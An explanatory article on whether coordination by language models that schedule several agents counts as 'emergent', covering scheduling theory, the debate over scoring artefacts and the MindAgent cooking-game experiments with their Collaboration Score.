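# Emergent coordination in large language models that schedule several agents: what counts as emergence and how it is tested

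## Scheduling several agents with a language model

A large language model is a computer program, trained on text, that continues the text a user gives it. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to direct teams of agents. The model receives a written description of a kitchen or a group of robots and outputs the next action for each agent. In *MindAgent*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the claim that a model can do this without training for the task. They called the ability emergent, a word with several meanings in this field.

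An agent is anything that acts in the task, whether a simulated robot that takes orders or a language model that chooses its own actions. Scheduling means deciding which agent does which step, with which tool, and when. Coordination means choosing actions that fit the actions of others, so that agents don't block each other or duplicate work. A team may finish on time without coordinating if one agent does all the work.

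### Models and prompts

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then usually train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it follows requests.

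The model generates a schedule the same way, token by token. No separate component searches possible schedules or checks that two robots aren't using the same stove, unless the experimenters add one. Many recent models write out long reasoning before the answer, where they can try an order of work and reject it.

The prompt is the text that the user gives the model. In a scheduling experiment, it typically contains the rules, the current state of the task and the commands that the agents accept. It may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples. Researchers call a prompt with demonstrations few-shot and a prompt without them zero-shot. In-context learning is an improvement in the model's performance that comes from the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

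According to Jurafsky and Martin, a demonstration seems to help mainly by showing the model the task and the output format, and even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve results. So a model that runs a kitchen better after seeing a worked example of one dish may have learned something about planning, or only how to phrase a command that the game accepts.

In many experiments the model gets more than one turn. After each turn, a program converts the model's text into commands, carries them out and describes the new state, sometimes with feedback such as a notice that a command was impossible. "Zero-shot" means only that the prompt had no worked examples, so the prompt can still contain many hints, and the feedback can add more.

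### The parts of a scheduling problem

A scheduling problem starts with a set of steps, each with a duration. Ordering constraints say which steps must end before others begin. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ParaCook*, a cooking benchmark for language models, represent this as a graph in which every step is a point and an arrow from step u to step v means that u comes first. An arrow can also carry a delay, for processes such as boiling that run without anyone's attention. If t(u) is the duration of u and d(u,v) the delay, then a valid schedule must satisfy

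start(v) ≥ start(u) + t(u) + d(u,v)

for every arrow. The cook is free during the delay, which is where much of the skill in scheduling lies.

Shared tools add a further restriction, because two agents who both need the only chopping board have to take turns. Some problems also set deadlines, after which an order expires and counts as a failure. The makespan is the time from the start of the schedule until its last step ends. A short makespan and few missed deadlines are separate goals, and a schedule can do well on either one and poorly on the other.

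Checking that a schedule obeys the rules is easy, but finding the best one soon takes a lot of computation because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. In the classic job-shop problem, each job must pass through several machines in a fixed sequence, and each machine handles one job at a time. With ten jobs and ten machines, each machine can take the jobs in 10! (about 3.6 million) orders, which makes roughly 4 × 10^65 combinations across all ten machines. Many of these are impossible because they leave machines waiting for each other forever, but far too many remain to list.

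In 1963, researchers posed a job-shop problem with 10 jobs and 10 machines that became famous for being hard to solve. According to Brucker (1994), an algorithm that Carlier and Pinson developed in 1987 was the first to solve it and prove the solution optimal. A commercial solver now takes less than a minute, according to ScheduleOpt's *JSPLib*, a running record of the best known results. Larger problems can still be difficult. Two problems with 20 jobs and 20 machines took a solver 40 hours each, and 100 of the 332 job-shop problems in the collection have no proven optimum. Difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. A solver needs less than a minute for some problems with 50 jobs and 15 machines, while some with 20 jobs and 15 machines still have no proven optimum.

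Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which is still an open question (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*). Many researchers had also relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with its number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation removes a common reason for thinking that exact solutions to such problems must take exponential time. But it gives schedulers no faster tool, and Fortnow and Gasarch expect that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best practical solvers for logic problems.

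On small test problems, a language model's schedule can be compared with the true optimum. Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison by reducing their cooking tasks to steps, durations and dependencies and giving these to an exact solver. They considered a complete translation of their full kitchen, with its walking distances and counters, extremely difficult. Where no optimum is available, a model's schedule must be compared with something else, such as the results of a simple rule or a human player.

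### Soup and salad

In a small example, soup needs 2 minutes of chopping and then 6 minutes of unattended boiling, and salad needs 4 minutes of chopping and then 2 minutes of tossing. A single cook has three hands-on steps and must chop the salad vegetables before tossing them, so only three orders are possible. A second cook adds more possible schedules, which depend on how many chopping boards there are.

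| Cooks and boards | Order of work | Soup ready | Salad ready | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cook | Chop for soup, chop for salad, toss | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
| One cook | Chop for salad, chop for soup, toss | 12 min | 8 min | 12 min |
| One cook | Chop for salad, toss, chop for soup | 14 min | 6 min | 14 min |
| Two cooks, one board | Soup gets the board first | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
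| Two cooks, one board | Salad gets the board first | 12 min | 6 min | 12 min |
| Two cooks, two boards | Both dishes start at once | 8 min | 6 min | 8 min |

If one cook starts the soup first and makes the salad while the pot boils, both dishes are done in 8 minutes. If the same cook finishes the salad before starting the soup, they take 14. A second cook can't reduce the time below 8 minutes, because the soup alone needs 2 minutes of preparation and 6 of boiling. Two cooks who use the cutting board for the salad first need 12 minutes, which is longer than one cook who starts with the soup.

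The order of tasks can matter more than the number of agents. *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) shows this for identical computer processors that share a priority list. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first task on the list whose predecessors are complete. In one example, three processors need 5 units of time to finish the tasks with one list and 3 units to finish the same tasks with another. Adding processors can even lengthen the total time if the other rules stay fixed. The ordering causes this delay, since a suitable new list always avoids it.

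Graham also proved a limit on how bad an order can be. Let T be the shortest makespan that any list achieves with n processors, and T′ the makespan with some other list. The work itself fills at most nT of processor time. A processor stands idle only while another one is executing a step in a single chain of dependent tasks, and such a chain can't last longer than T, so the idle time of the other n − 1 processors is at most (n − 1)T. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

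T′ ≤ (2 − 1/n) T.

With two processors, even the worst list takes at most 50 percent longer than the best. In Graham's setting, a random order would therefore do as well, or nearly as well, as a model's schedule that is "within 40 percent of the optimum", provided that no processor idles while a task is ready. In a kitchen, a bad order can add more time, because shared boards and unattended pots fall outside Graham's model. The single cook who leaves the soup until last never rests while there is something to do, but still takes 75 percent longer than necessary.

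Experiments with language models show a similar limit on the benefit of adding agents. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated kitchens two workstations of each type and varied the team from one to three agents. A second agent shortened successful runs considerably, but a third added little. They attribute the third agent's small effect to the limited number of workstations.

A good result also need not show coordination. Suppose that two agents deliver both dishes in 8 minutes, the best possible time. One agent may have done all the work while the other stood idle, each may have made one dish on its own board while ignoring the other, or the two may have negotiated over a single board. The makespan is the same in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues use the term "false parallelism" for the case in which one agent works while others wait. They suspect it in some of their 2025 runs with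 Claude Opus 4.1, because adding agents made those schedules slower and left the agents less busy. Telling such cases apart requires a record of which agent did what. It also helps to use a task on which a lone agent would do measurably worse.

### One planner or several

Researchers use language models to control several agents in two main ways. In the first, one model, called a central planner or dispatcher, receives the whole state and issues a command to every agent. In the second, the agents are separate instances of a language model that each choose their own action, with or without exchanging messages.

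The main difficulty for a central planner is the number of combinations. If each agent has ten possible commands, two agents have 100 joint commands and four have 10,000. The commands must also be compatible. Sending both cooks to the only board creates a conflict, and if the game executes commands one after another, their order within a turn can decide whether they work. But the planner doesn't have to predict what the second cook will do, because it decides that itself. Gong and colleagues accordingly treat their kitchen mathematically as a single-agent problem in which the decision-maker sees everything. Success there is evidence of planning for several agents, but it doesn't show whether several decision-makers could adapt to one another.

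Centralizing every decision has other drawbacks. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) points out that all observations must be sent to the centre and that the quality of the result depends entirely on the central model. *DynaHMRC* (2026) gives an example from simulation in which a central planner misjudged the task's progress and left every robot idle. Both papers propose decentralized systems, which is a reason to emphasize such failures, but the mechanism is plausible.

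Separate agents have the opposite problem. Each chooses from a short list of actions, but the right choice depends on what the others are about to do. Two cooks may both reach for the board, or both start the soup while nobody makes the salad. Copies of one model with the same prompt and the same view are especially prone to this, because the action that looks best to one also looks best to the other. Messages can help, but they take extra time and text, and a promise to make the salad is useful only if the sender keeps it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual argument for separate agents, which is that deciding from partial knowledge or local communication makes a team more robust and easier to enlarge.

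Work can also be split between a central controller and agents that route tasks among themselves. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied this split on reasoning questions, using the model Qwen3-Next-80B. In five of six test settings, some mixture had a higher average accuracy than either pure form. This is weak evidence for mixing, because 13 of the 15 configurations tested were mixtures. If all 15 were equally good, a mixture would come first by chance about 87 percent of the time, or roughly five times in six. The paper's more cautious finding, that no single configuration is best across all tasks, is easier to accept. The results may not carry over from reasoning questions to tasks where agents share limited equipment, such as a kitchen with one chopping board.

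Whichever arrangement an experiment uses, a schedule's reported success depends on the model, the prompt, the feedback and the scoring. Suppose a language model runs the soup-and-salad kitchen and finishes in 8 minutes. It may have inferred that the pot can boil while the salad is being made. But the prompt could have included advice to start slow dishes first, or a demonstration in which a stew went on the stove before a side dish was made. The model could also have finished the salad first in an earlier attempt, received a notice that the run had taken 14 minutes, and reversed the order. If every run that ends within 15 minutes counts as a success, the scoring hides any difference between schedules, because all six in the table get full marks. Evidence for each reported success therefore has to show how much of it came from the model and how much from the prompt, the feedback and the scoring.

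## Three meanings of "emergent"

A language model's success at running a kitchen may be called "emergent" in three senses. First, smaller models of the same kind may fail at the task. Second, the model may succeed without having been trained to schedule, which is roughly what Gong and colleagues meant. Third, several models may achieve something together that none of them can do alone. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Testing for emergence with scale requires a series of models that differ only in size or training. Testing for emergence without task training requires control over what the training data and the prompt supplied, and testing for emergence from interaction requires comparing the group with its parts.

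### Emergence with scale

The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a typical graph, performance stays near the level of random guessing as models grow and then rises well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Three-digit addition is a standard example. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the problems right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

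The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data can bring it to smaller models. They also describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. But Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without such a redesign.

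The benefit of a prompting method can also emerge with scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model for intermediate steps before the answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

Comparisons between commercial models rarely isolate a single cause. If GPT-4 runs a kitchen better than GPT-3.5, the cause may be size, training text or later instruction training, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate their effects.

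### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model with N parameters picks each token correctly with probability p, and that p rises smoothly with size, for instance as

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0.

If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are right, accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right. For long answers, accuracy stays near zero as p first improves, then climbs steeply.

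The same arithmetic applies to cooking. Suppose a dish needs 12 correct steps and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Accuracy per step | Correct steps out of 12, on average | Dish succeeds | Three such dishes all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.6 | 7% | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 10.8 | 28% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 11.4 | 54% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 11.9 | 89% | 70% |

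Between the top and bottom rows, the number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while the share of finished dishes rises almost thirteenfold. A researcher who tests the weakest model on 50 sets of three dishes will almost certainly see no successes and may conclude that it can't cook at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. In a kitchen, one missing ingredient can block every later step. A model can also recover from an error if the game reports an impossible command and lets the model try again. If each failed step gets one retry with the same chance of success, a per-step accuracy of 0.80 becomes 0.96, and the dish succeeds in 61 percent of attempts instead of 7 percent. So adding feedback to an experiment can greatly increase the success rate with no change in the model.

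To test their explanation, they scored four GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. Ability appeared suddenly in the largest model when only perfect answers earned credit, but performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted the tokens someone would have to change, add or remove to correct each answer. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models got more answers exactly right than chance would allow.

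In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, both of which give full credit or none. How much this proves depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. The researchers showed more directly that the choice of metric can produce a jump when they deliberately created one in image models, by counting a model as successful only if it classified several images in a row correctly.

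Scheduling scores are especially prone to this effect. A kitchen game usually counts an order only when the finished dish arrives, so one wrong step can erase the credit for all the others. Deadlines add another threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a cutoff. Suppose five models, each ten times larger than the last, finish an order in 20, 17, 14, 11 and 8 minutes. With a 12-minute deadline, the first three always fail and the last two always succeed, so the ability appears to emerge at the fourth model. With a 15-minute deadline, it appears to emerge at the third.

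Shared tools can make the jump steeper because a late dish occupies the stove and delays the next order. Using many different deadlines makes the jump more gradual. The simplest precaution is to report how many steps the agents completed and how late each order was, along with the share of orders that counted.

### Replies to the scoring argument

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of its training text. At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the correct token a probability of about 11 percent, on a geometric average. An ability is emergent under this definition if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

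One study trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and school mathematics problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes performed alike when their loss was the same.

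This threshold survived a change of metric. One continuous measure was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better. On a question with four options, equal probabilities give

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues also saw the score improve before the threshold, but only to 0.75, which a model gets by giving every option equal probability. A model can improve that far just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers. This is a good reply to Schaeffer and colleagues for multiple-choice exams, where the score from guessing is known exactly.

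The loss-based definition has problems. Du and colleagues note that losses aren't comparable between models that learned from different texts or split words into tokens differently. Berti and colleagues describe a more serious problem, found by Elhady and colleagues in 2025, that models with nearly equal losses can differ in ability. Elhady's team trained two versions of Llama 2 7B further on a new language, mixing 20 percent English text into the training data for one of them. The two versions predicted the new language almost equally well, but their accuracy on test questions differed by up to seven percentage points. The definition is also no help for most kitchen experiments, because companies seldom publish the pretraining loss of their commercial models.

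Another reply accepts the arithmetic but defends the all-or-nothing score. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong and so get most of the credit under the smoother metric, but its answer is off by 7,000. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the related point that changing the metric doesn't change the fact that a model has acquired an ability. A kitchen that gets 11 of every 12 steps right may complete no orders. Completed orders are therefore the right thing to count for someone deciding whether to use the model, and the jump in that count matters to them.

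But a jump in completed orders is poor evidence that the larger model plans in a new way, since p^12 gives the same curve even if its way of planning hasn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues say the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

Newer experiments suggest that some jumps are real and that chance affects where they appear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports repeated training runs of the same kind of small model from different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, success and failure, even under a continuous measure (the loss on the worst token of each answer). According to the survey by Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 models of each size on counting and addition. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rose smoothly with size. A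 graph based on one training run per size can therefore jump by chance, although the split between success and failure is real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sharp changes that occur together in several continuous measures, such as word length.

By contrast, Sun and Wang in 2025 analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. This doesn't rule out jumps within a family of models, because the combined curve will look gradual if different families jump at different sizes.

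All-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the reported jumps, but not all. None of these experiments involved scheduling, so whether the ability to schedule agents emerges with scale in this sense remains an open question.

### Emergence without task training

Wei and colleagues also say that the tasks in their few-shot tests were "not explicitly included in pre-training". Other researchers make this the whole definition. Rogers and Luccioni's list of definitions, which Havlík quotes, includes a property that a model shows "despite not being explicitly trained for it". This definition does not require a jump, and a small model can meet it.

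The same list also defines an emergent property as one that the model learned from its pretraining data. An ability can fit both this definition and "not explicitly trained", although the two sound opposed. For example, a model may learn from recipes, restaurant manuals and project plans to start the slowest dish first, even though nobody set scheduling as a training task. "Not explicitly trained" describes both a model that recalls this advice and one that works out the order itself.

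This makes the claim hard to prove. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, list its assumptions: the ability is new and general, simpler models lack it, and it doesn't depend on memorized text or other shortcuts. In their view, nobody has conclusively verified any of them.

Researchers can know what a model has seen by training it on text they control completely. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. Researchers who study a finished commercial model can't do this. They can make memorized text less useful, for example by renaming objects and actions, but they can't rule out that the model has seen a similar problem.

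The prompt is easier to control. Berti and colleagues describe how Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks, with and without demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one of which mainly tested memory and the other grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities were mostly in-context learning. Berti and colleagues warn that this conclusion may no longer hold because later models are so much better. But the method still works, and a kitchen experiment can use it by removing the demonstrations, hints and feedback one at a time.

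Some writers count in-context learning itself as emergence. On that view, a model that learns to run a kitchen from one worked example has shown an emergent ability. It still matters whether the example showed only the command format or also a good order of work.

### Emergence from interaction

The older scientific use of "emergent" concerns wholes and parts. Havlík describes emergence as the appearance of a property that no part can attain alone and that requires the parts to work together. The parts in Havlík's account are artificial neurons inside one model. In a team, the parts are agents, so evidence about neurons can't show whether a team has abilities that its members lack.

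Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. Together, these habits let the flock avoid obstacles in a coordinated way. Krakauer and colleagues insist that establishing emergence requires describing what each bird does as well as how the whole flock behaves.

A central planner can't provide evidence for this kind of emergence, because only one model makes decisions. Its ability to coordinate agents may still emerge with scale or without training on the task.

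Even with separate agents, a faster finish isn't enough to show emergent coordination, since cooks who ignore each other can also finish faster. A test has to compare the group's performance with that of one member alone, and with that of members who can't observe or message each other. Synergy, a formal measure of the information about an outcome that several agents carry only jointly, can help.

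For coordination to count as emergent, the experimenters must also not have supplied it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish role-based from emergent interaction in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. If someone writes prompts that assign one agent to chop and another to watch the stove, that person has supplied the division of labour.

### A simpler description inside the model

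Krakauer and colleagues reject the jump in a curve as a test of emergence. They argue that in the natural sciences, emergence means at least that a system has become predictable through a simpler description, which leaves out most of the detail. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following any molecule. A simpler description and a sudden change can each occur without the other. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, but that leap in performance doesn't make the program emergent.

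They see a further difficulty with language models. A crystal's properties arise from many nearly identical atoms that nobody designed or trained to produce them. Training adjusts each weight of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of human writing, so impressive behaviour may come from structure already in the text. They conclude that someone has to look inside the model.

For a scheduler, this would mean finding a few internal variables that are enough to predict the next command, perhaps ones that track which boards are free and when each pot will be done. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard. They ask whether a small internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether a researcher who knows the mechanism can ignore the individual weights. Most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei collected have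 never been tested this way.

The survey describes work related to planning by Dong and colleagues, who examined the internal state of language models just before the first word of a response. From this state, simple classifiers could predict the response's length and number of reasoning steps, even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests that the models determine some features of a response in advance. It doesn't show that they use this information to choose each step, and a plan for a paragraph is much simpler than a timetable for a shared kitchen.

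Havlík puts less emphasis on finding a mechanism and calls a model's abilities emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of individual neurons. Havlík draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a system weakly emergent if the only way to work out its large-scale behaviour is to simulate it. This definition is a poor test for scheduling because almost any large neural network would meet it, including one that schedules agents badly. A model can fail to meet the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, but researchers can't apply that standard to models whose weights are secret, and its proponents admit that they have no theory of which tasks require a model to reorganize internally.

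### Model, task, metric and prompt together

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) make a more practical proposal in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*. They treat emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt taken together. The combination is emergent if small models do badly, large ones do well, and the improvement departs from the trend the researchers expected. Schaeffer and colleagues had already analysed combinations of task, metric and model family. The prompt matters too because an ability may improve suddenly with one prompting method and steadily with another.

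O'Brien and colleagues applied this definition to four versions of the programming model CodeGen, with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters. The tasks were fixing bugs, translating code and writing short descriptions of code changes. They fitted a straight line to the scores and called a result emergent if the scores lay more than 0.10 from the line on average (on a scale from 0 to 1). They found no emergence.

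This negative result is weak because the test can miss a very large jump, though the definition it applies is more useful. The largest model is far bigger than the other three, so the line runs close to its score. If the first three models had scored 0 and the largest 80 percent, the average distance from the line would have been about 0.096, and the test would have classed the result as predictable.

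Under the definition, the claim "GPT-4 can coordinate agents" is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the dishes, the number of agents, how successful orders are counted, and the full prompt. In a kitchen, the prompt has to include any feedback, because the model also reads that text before choosing the next command. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a claim is stronger if it still holds under a different metric, selection of test cases and prompt, and after an examination of the mechanism. Coordination that disappears when someone rewords the instructions is a prompt-specific effect.

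A result that depends on a particular prompt can still be valuable. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models but not small ones, so the model must contribute something. The result's value depends on how much of the solution the prompt contains. In a kitchen task, for example, advice to put the soup on first solves part of the scheduling problem, while a request to reason step by step includes nothing about kitchens.

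The four-part definition also shows how many combinations could produce a jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which makes 88,000 combinations. With five prompts for each, there would be 440,000. A kitchen experiment involves far fewer combinations, but a researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the best score will still tend to overstate what the model can do. Choosing the prompt on one set of orders and measuring performance on another avoids this.

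## MindAgent: a language model runs a kitchen

In 2023, Gong and colleagues tested language models, mainly GPT-4, in a cooking game called CuisineWorld. They prompted the models with a system called MindAgent and measured performance with a metric called the Collaboration Score. GPT-4 was the central planner for two, three or four simulated robots. The researchers didn't train it on the game, so it had to get the rules from the prompt.

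### The game

CuisineWorld is a simplified, text-based version of the video game Overcooked!, in which players share a kitchen and race to fill orders. It has 10 types of location (a storage area, a serving table and eight cooking tools), 27 ingredients and 33 dishes. The researchers divided the dishes into 12 levels, mainly by the number of tools they require. Level 3, for example, has salmon sushi and tuna sushi, and the harder level 5 has three pasta dishes.

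At every time step, the planner gives each agent one of five commands:

- *goto* sends the agent to a location.
- *get* makes it pick up an item.
- *put* makes it put down whatever it holds.
- *activate* turns on a tool.
- *noop* leaves the agent idle.

Even a simple dish like tuna sashimi, which is just chopped raw tuna, takes eight commands plus waiting time. An agent has to go to storage, get the fish, go to the cutting board, put the fish on it and activate the board. When the chopping is done, the agent has to get the sashimi, go to the serving table and put the dish down.

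Any agent can go to any location at any time, so agents never block each other's path, unlike in the original video game. They compete only for tools. No agent can touch a tool while it is running, and an agent that is busy operating one ignores commands.

New orders arrive at a fixed interval. An order is completed when the dish reaches the serving table and fails if the dish doesn't get there within the order's lifetime, which depends on the complexity of the dish. The planner doesn't know in advance which dishes customers will order.

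Each level runs at five different intervals between orders. To set them, Gong and colleagues estimated how long one agent would need to fill one order, allowing three commands for each link in the recipe and adding the running time of the tools. They multiplied this estimate by 0.3 and then by 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3, so a new order arrives after 30 percent of the estimated time at the busiest setting and 90 percent at the slowest.

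### One time step

Gong and colleagues treat the game as a single-agent problem, so one "action" is the whole list of commands, one for each agent.

MindAgent uses a central planner largely to save money. Separate agents would each need their own copy of the recipes, rules and demonstration, a description of what the others were doing, and their own call to the model at every step. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, later tested newer models on CuisineWorld with one to six agents. When each agent was a separate copy of Llama 70B, the cost of the test rose from $3.70 with one agent to $26 with six. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more expensive model, as the central planner, the cost rose only from $17.50 to $27.10.

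In MindAgent, each step begins with a prompt that has six parts. Four of them stay the same throughout a game:

- The recipes list the ingredients, tool and result for every intermediate and final product.
- The instructions explain the commands and tools, and name all the intermediate products that agents can make.
- A section called "inference knowledge" contains hints, written by people, that help the model avoid errors and use the agents together.
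- The demonstration shows, step by step, how to prepare a dish that doesn't occur in the current level.

The other two parts change as the game goes on. One describes the current state, including where each agent is, what it is holding, what each tool contains and which tools are running. The other is a history of earlier states, limited to a fixed number of recent steps because a whole game wouldn't fit in the prompt.

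GPT-4 then replies in ordinary text. A program picks out the commands by matching patterns, since the reply may also contain reasoning or an apology for an earlier mistake. The program checks whether each command is possible and returns an error message if it isn't. If GPT-4 gives two commands to the same agent, for instance, the message is "agent IDs cannot be the same". The program also returns success messages, such as "collect finish" when an agent has picked up an item.

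The game carries out the commands one after another, so a command to empty a pan must come before the command to refill it. The game then describes the new state, and the cycle starts again.

The recipes specify how to make each dish, and the checks catch impossible commands. GPT-4 still has to decide which order to work on first, which agent should do each step, and what the agents should do while a tool is running. Replays showed failures in all three decisions. GPT-4 sometimes overlooked the order at the top of the list until it expired. Sometimes it told an agent to take food out of a tool that was still running, and when the command failed, it gave the agent other work instead of letting it wait. With several dishes in progress, it often had trouble assigning agents to the right steps.

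The error messages improved the kitchen's performance considerably. In one test, the score fell by more than half when the researchers removed the feedback.

### The assignment problem on paper

Gong and colleagues also write the planner's task as an optimization problem. Let v(p,i,m) be 1 if agent i does step m of order p, and 0 otherwise. Let u(p,i,m) be the quality of the agent's work minus its cost, or minus infinity if the agent can't do that step. The aim is to choose the values of v that maximize

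Σ u(p,i,m) · v(p,i,m),

where the sum runs over all orders, agents and steps. There are two restrictions. At most one agent may do each step, and the total working time must stay within a limit:

Σ τ(p,i,m) · v(p,i,m) ≤ T_max,

where τ(p,i,m) is the time that agent i needs for the step.

MindAgent states that this problem can't be solved in polynomial time and gives it to a language model instead. GPT-4 receives the restrictions as sentences in its instructions and the rewards as messages such as "collect finish", not the equation with numbers filled in. Nothing in MindAgent computes the best assignment, so the experiment doesn't show how close GPT-4 came to it.

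The equation also leaves out most of what makes a kitchen hard to run. It doesn't account for shared tools, deadlines for individual orders, or the need to chop ingredients before cooking them. It also adds up the working time of all agents, so two agents working side by side for 10 steps use as much of the limit as one agent working for 20.

The remaining problem is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, but a standard method solves it quickly when all the times are small whole numbers. For 300 steps of work, four agents and a limit of 60 time units, the method needs roughly 300 × 4 × 60 = 72,000 simple operations, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. The difficulty comes from the omitted rules and from orders the planner can't foresee.

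### The Collaboration Score

The Collaboration Score (CoS) is the share of orders completed, averaged over the different arrival rates:

CoS = (1/M) Σ completedᵢ / (completedᵢ + failedᵢ).

The sum runs over all M rates, and M is five in the main experiments. Gong and colleagues reason that almost any team can keep up when orders are rare. Every team eventually falls behind as orders arrive faster, but one that works together well should keep up at higher rates.

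On level 3 with four agents, GPT-4 got the following results:

| Arrival rate | Completed | Completed or failed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 16 | 27 | 0.593 |
| Second | 16 | 19 | 0.842 |
| Third | 15 | 17 | 0.882 |
| Fourth | 12 | 13 | 0.923 |
| Slowest | 12 | 12 | 1.000 |
| **Average (CoS)** | | | **0.848** |

The CoS gives every rate equal weight, however many orders it includes, so an order at the slowest rate counts more than twice as much as one at the busiest. This is why the CoS is 0.848, higher than the 81 percent of orders the agents completed (71 of 88).

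The score does not indicate the best result a perfect planner could achieve, but that can be estimated roughly from how the researchers set the intervals. Suppose a dish takes one agent as long as they calculated, and agents can divide the work evenly. Two agents then finish a dish, on average, in 50 percent of the single-agent time. At the busiest rate, a new order arrives after only 30 percent of that time, so they can complete about 60 percent of the orders. They can complete about 90 percent at the second-busiest rate and all of them at the other rates. The highest possible CoS would be about 0.90 for two agents, 0.98 for three and 1 for four.

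The true limits could be lower because agents may have to wait for the same tool, or higher because an agent may be able to do something else while a tool runs. Either way, two agents that score 0.7 are probably performing better than four agents with the same score.

CoS also ignores speed within the deadline, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure completion time as well in their later kitchen benchmark.

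Orders still open when the game ends don't count toward the share completed, since they have neither succeeded nor failed. If three orders had been open at the end of the busiest games in the table, counting them would have lowered the share from 16/27 to 16/30, or from 59 to 53 percent.

Like the makespan, the score doesn't depend on which agent did the work. Gong and colleagues never tested one agent working alone, so their scores can't show how much the second agent contributed.

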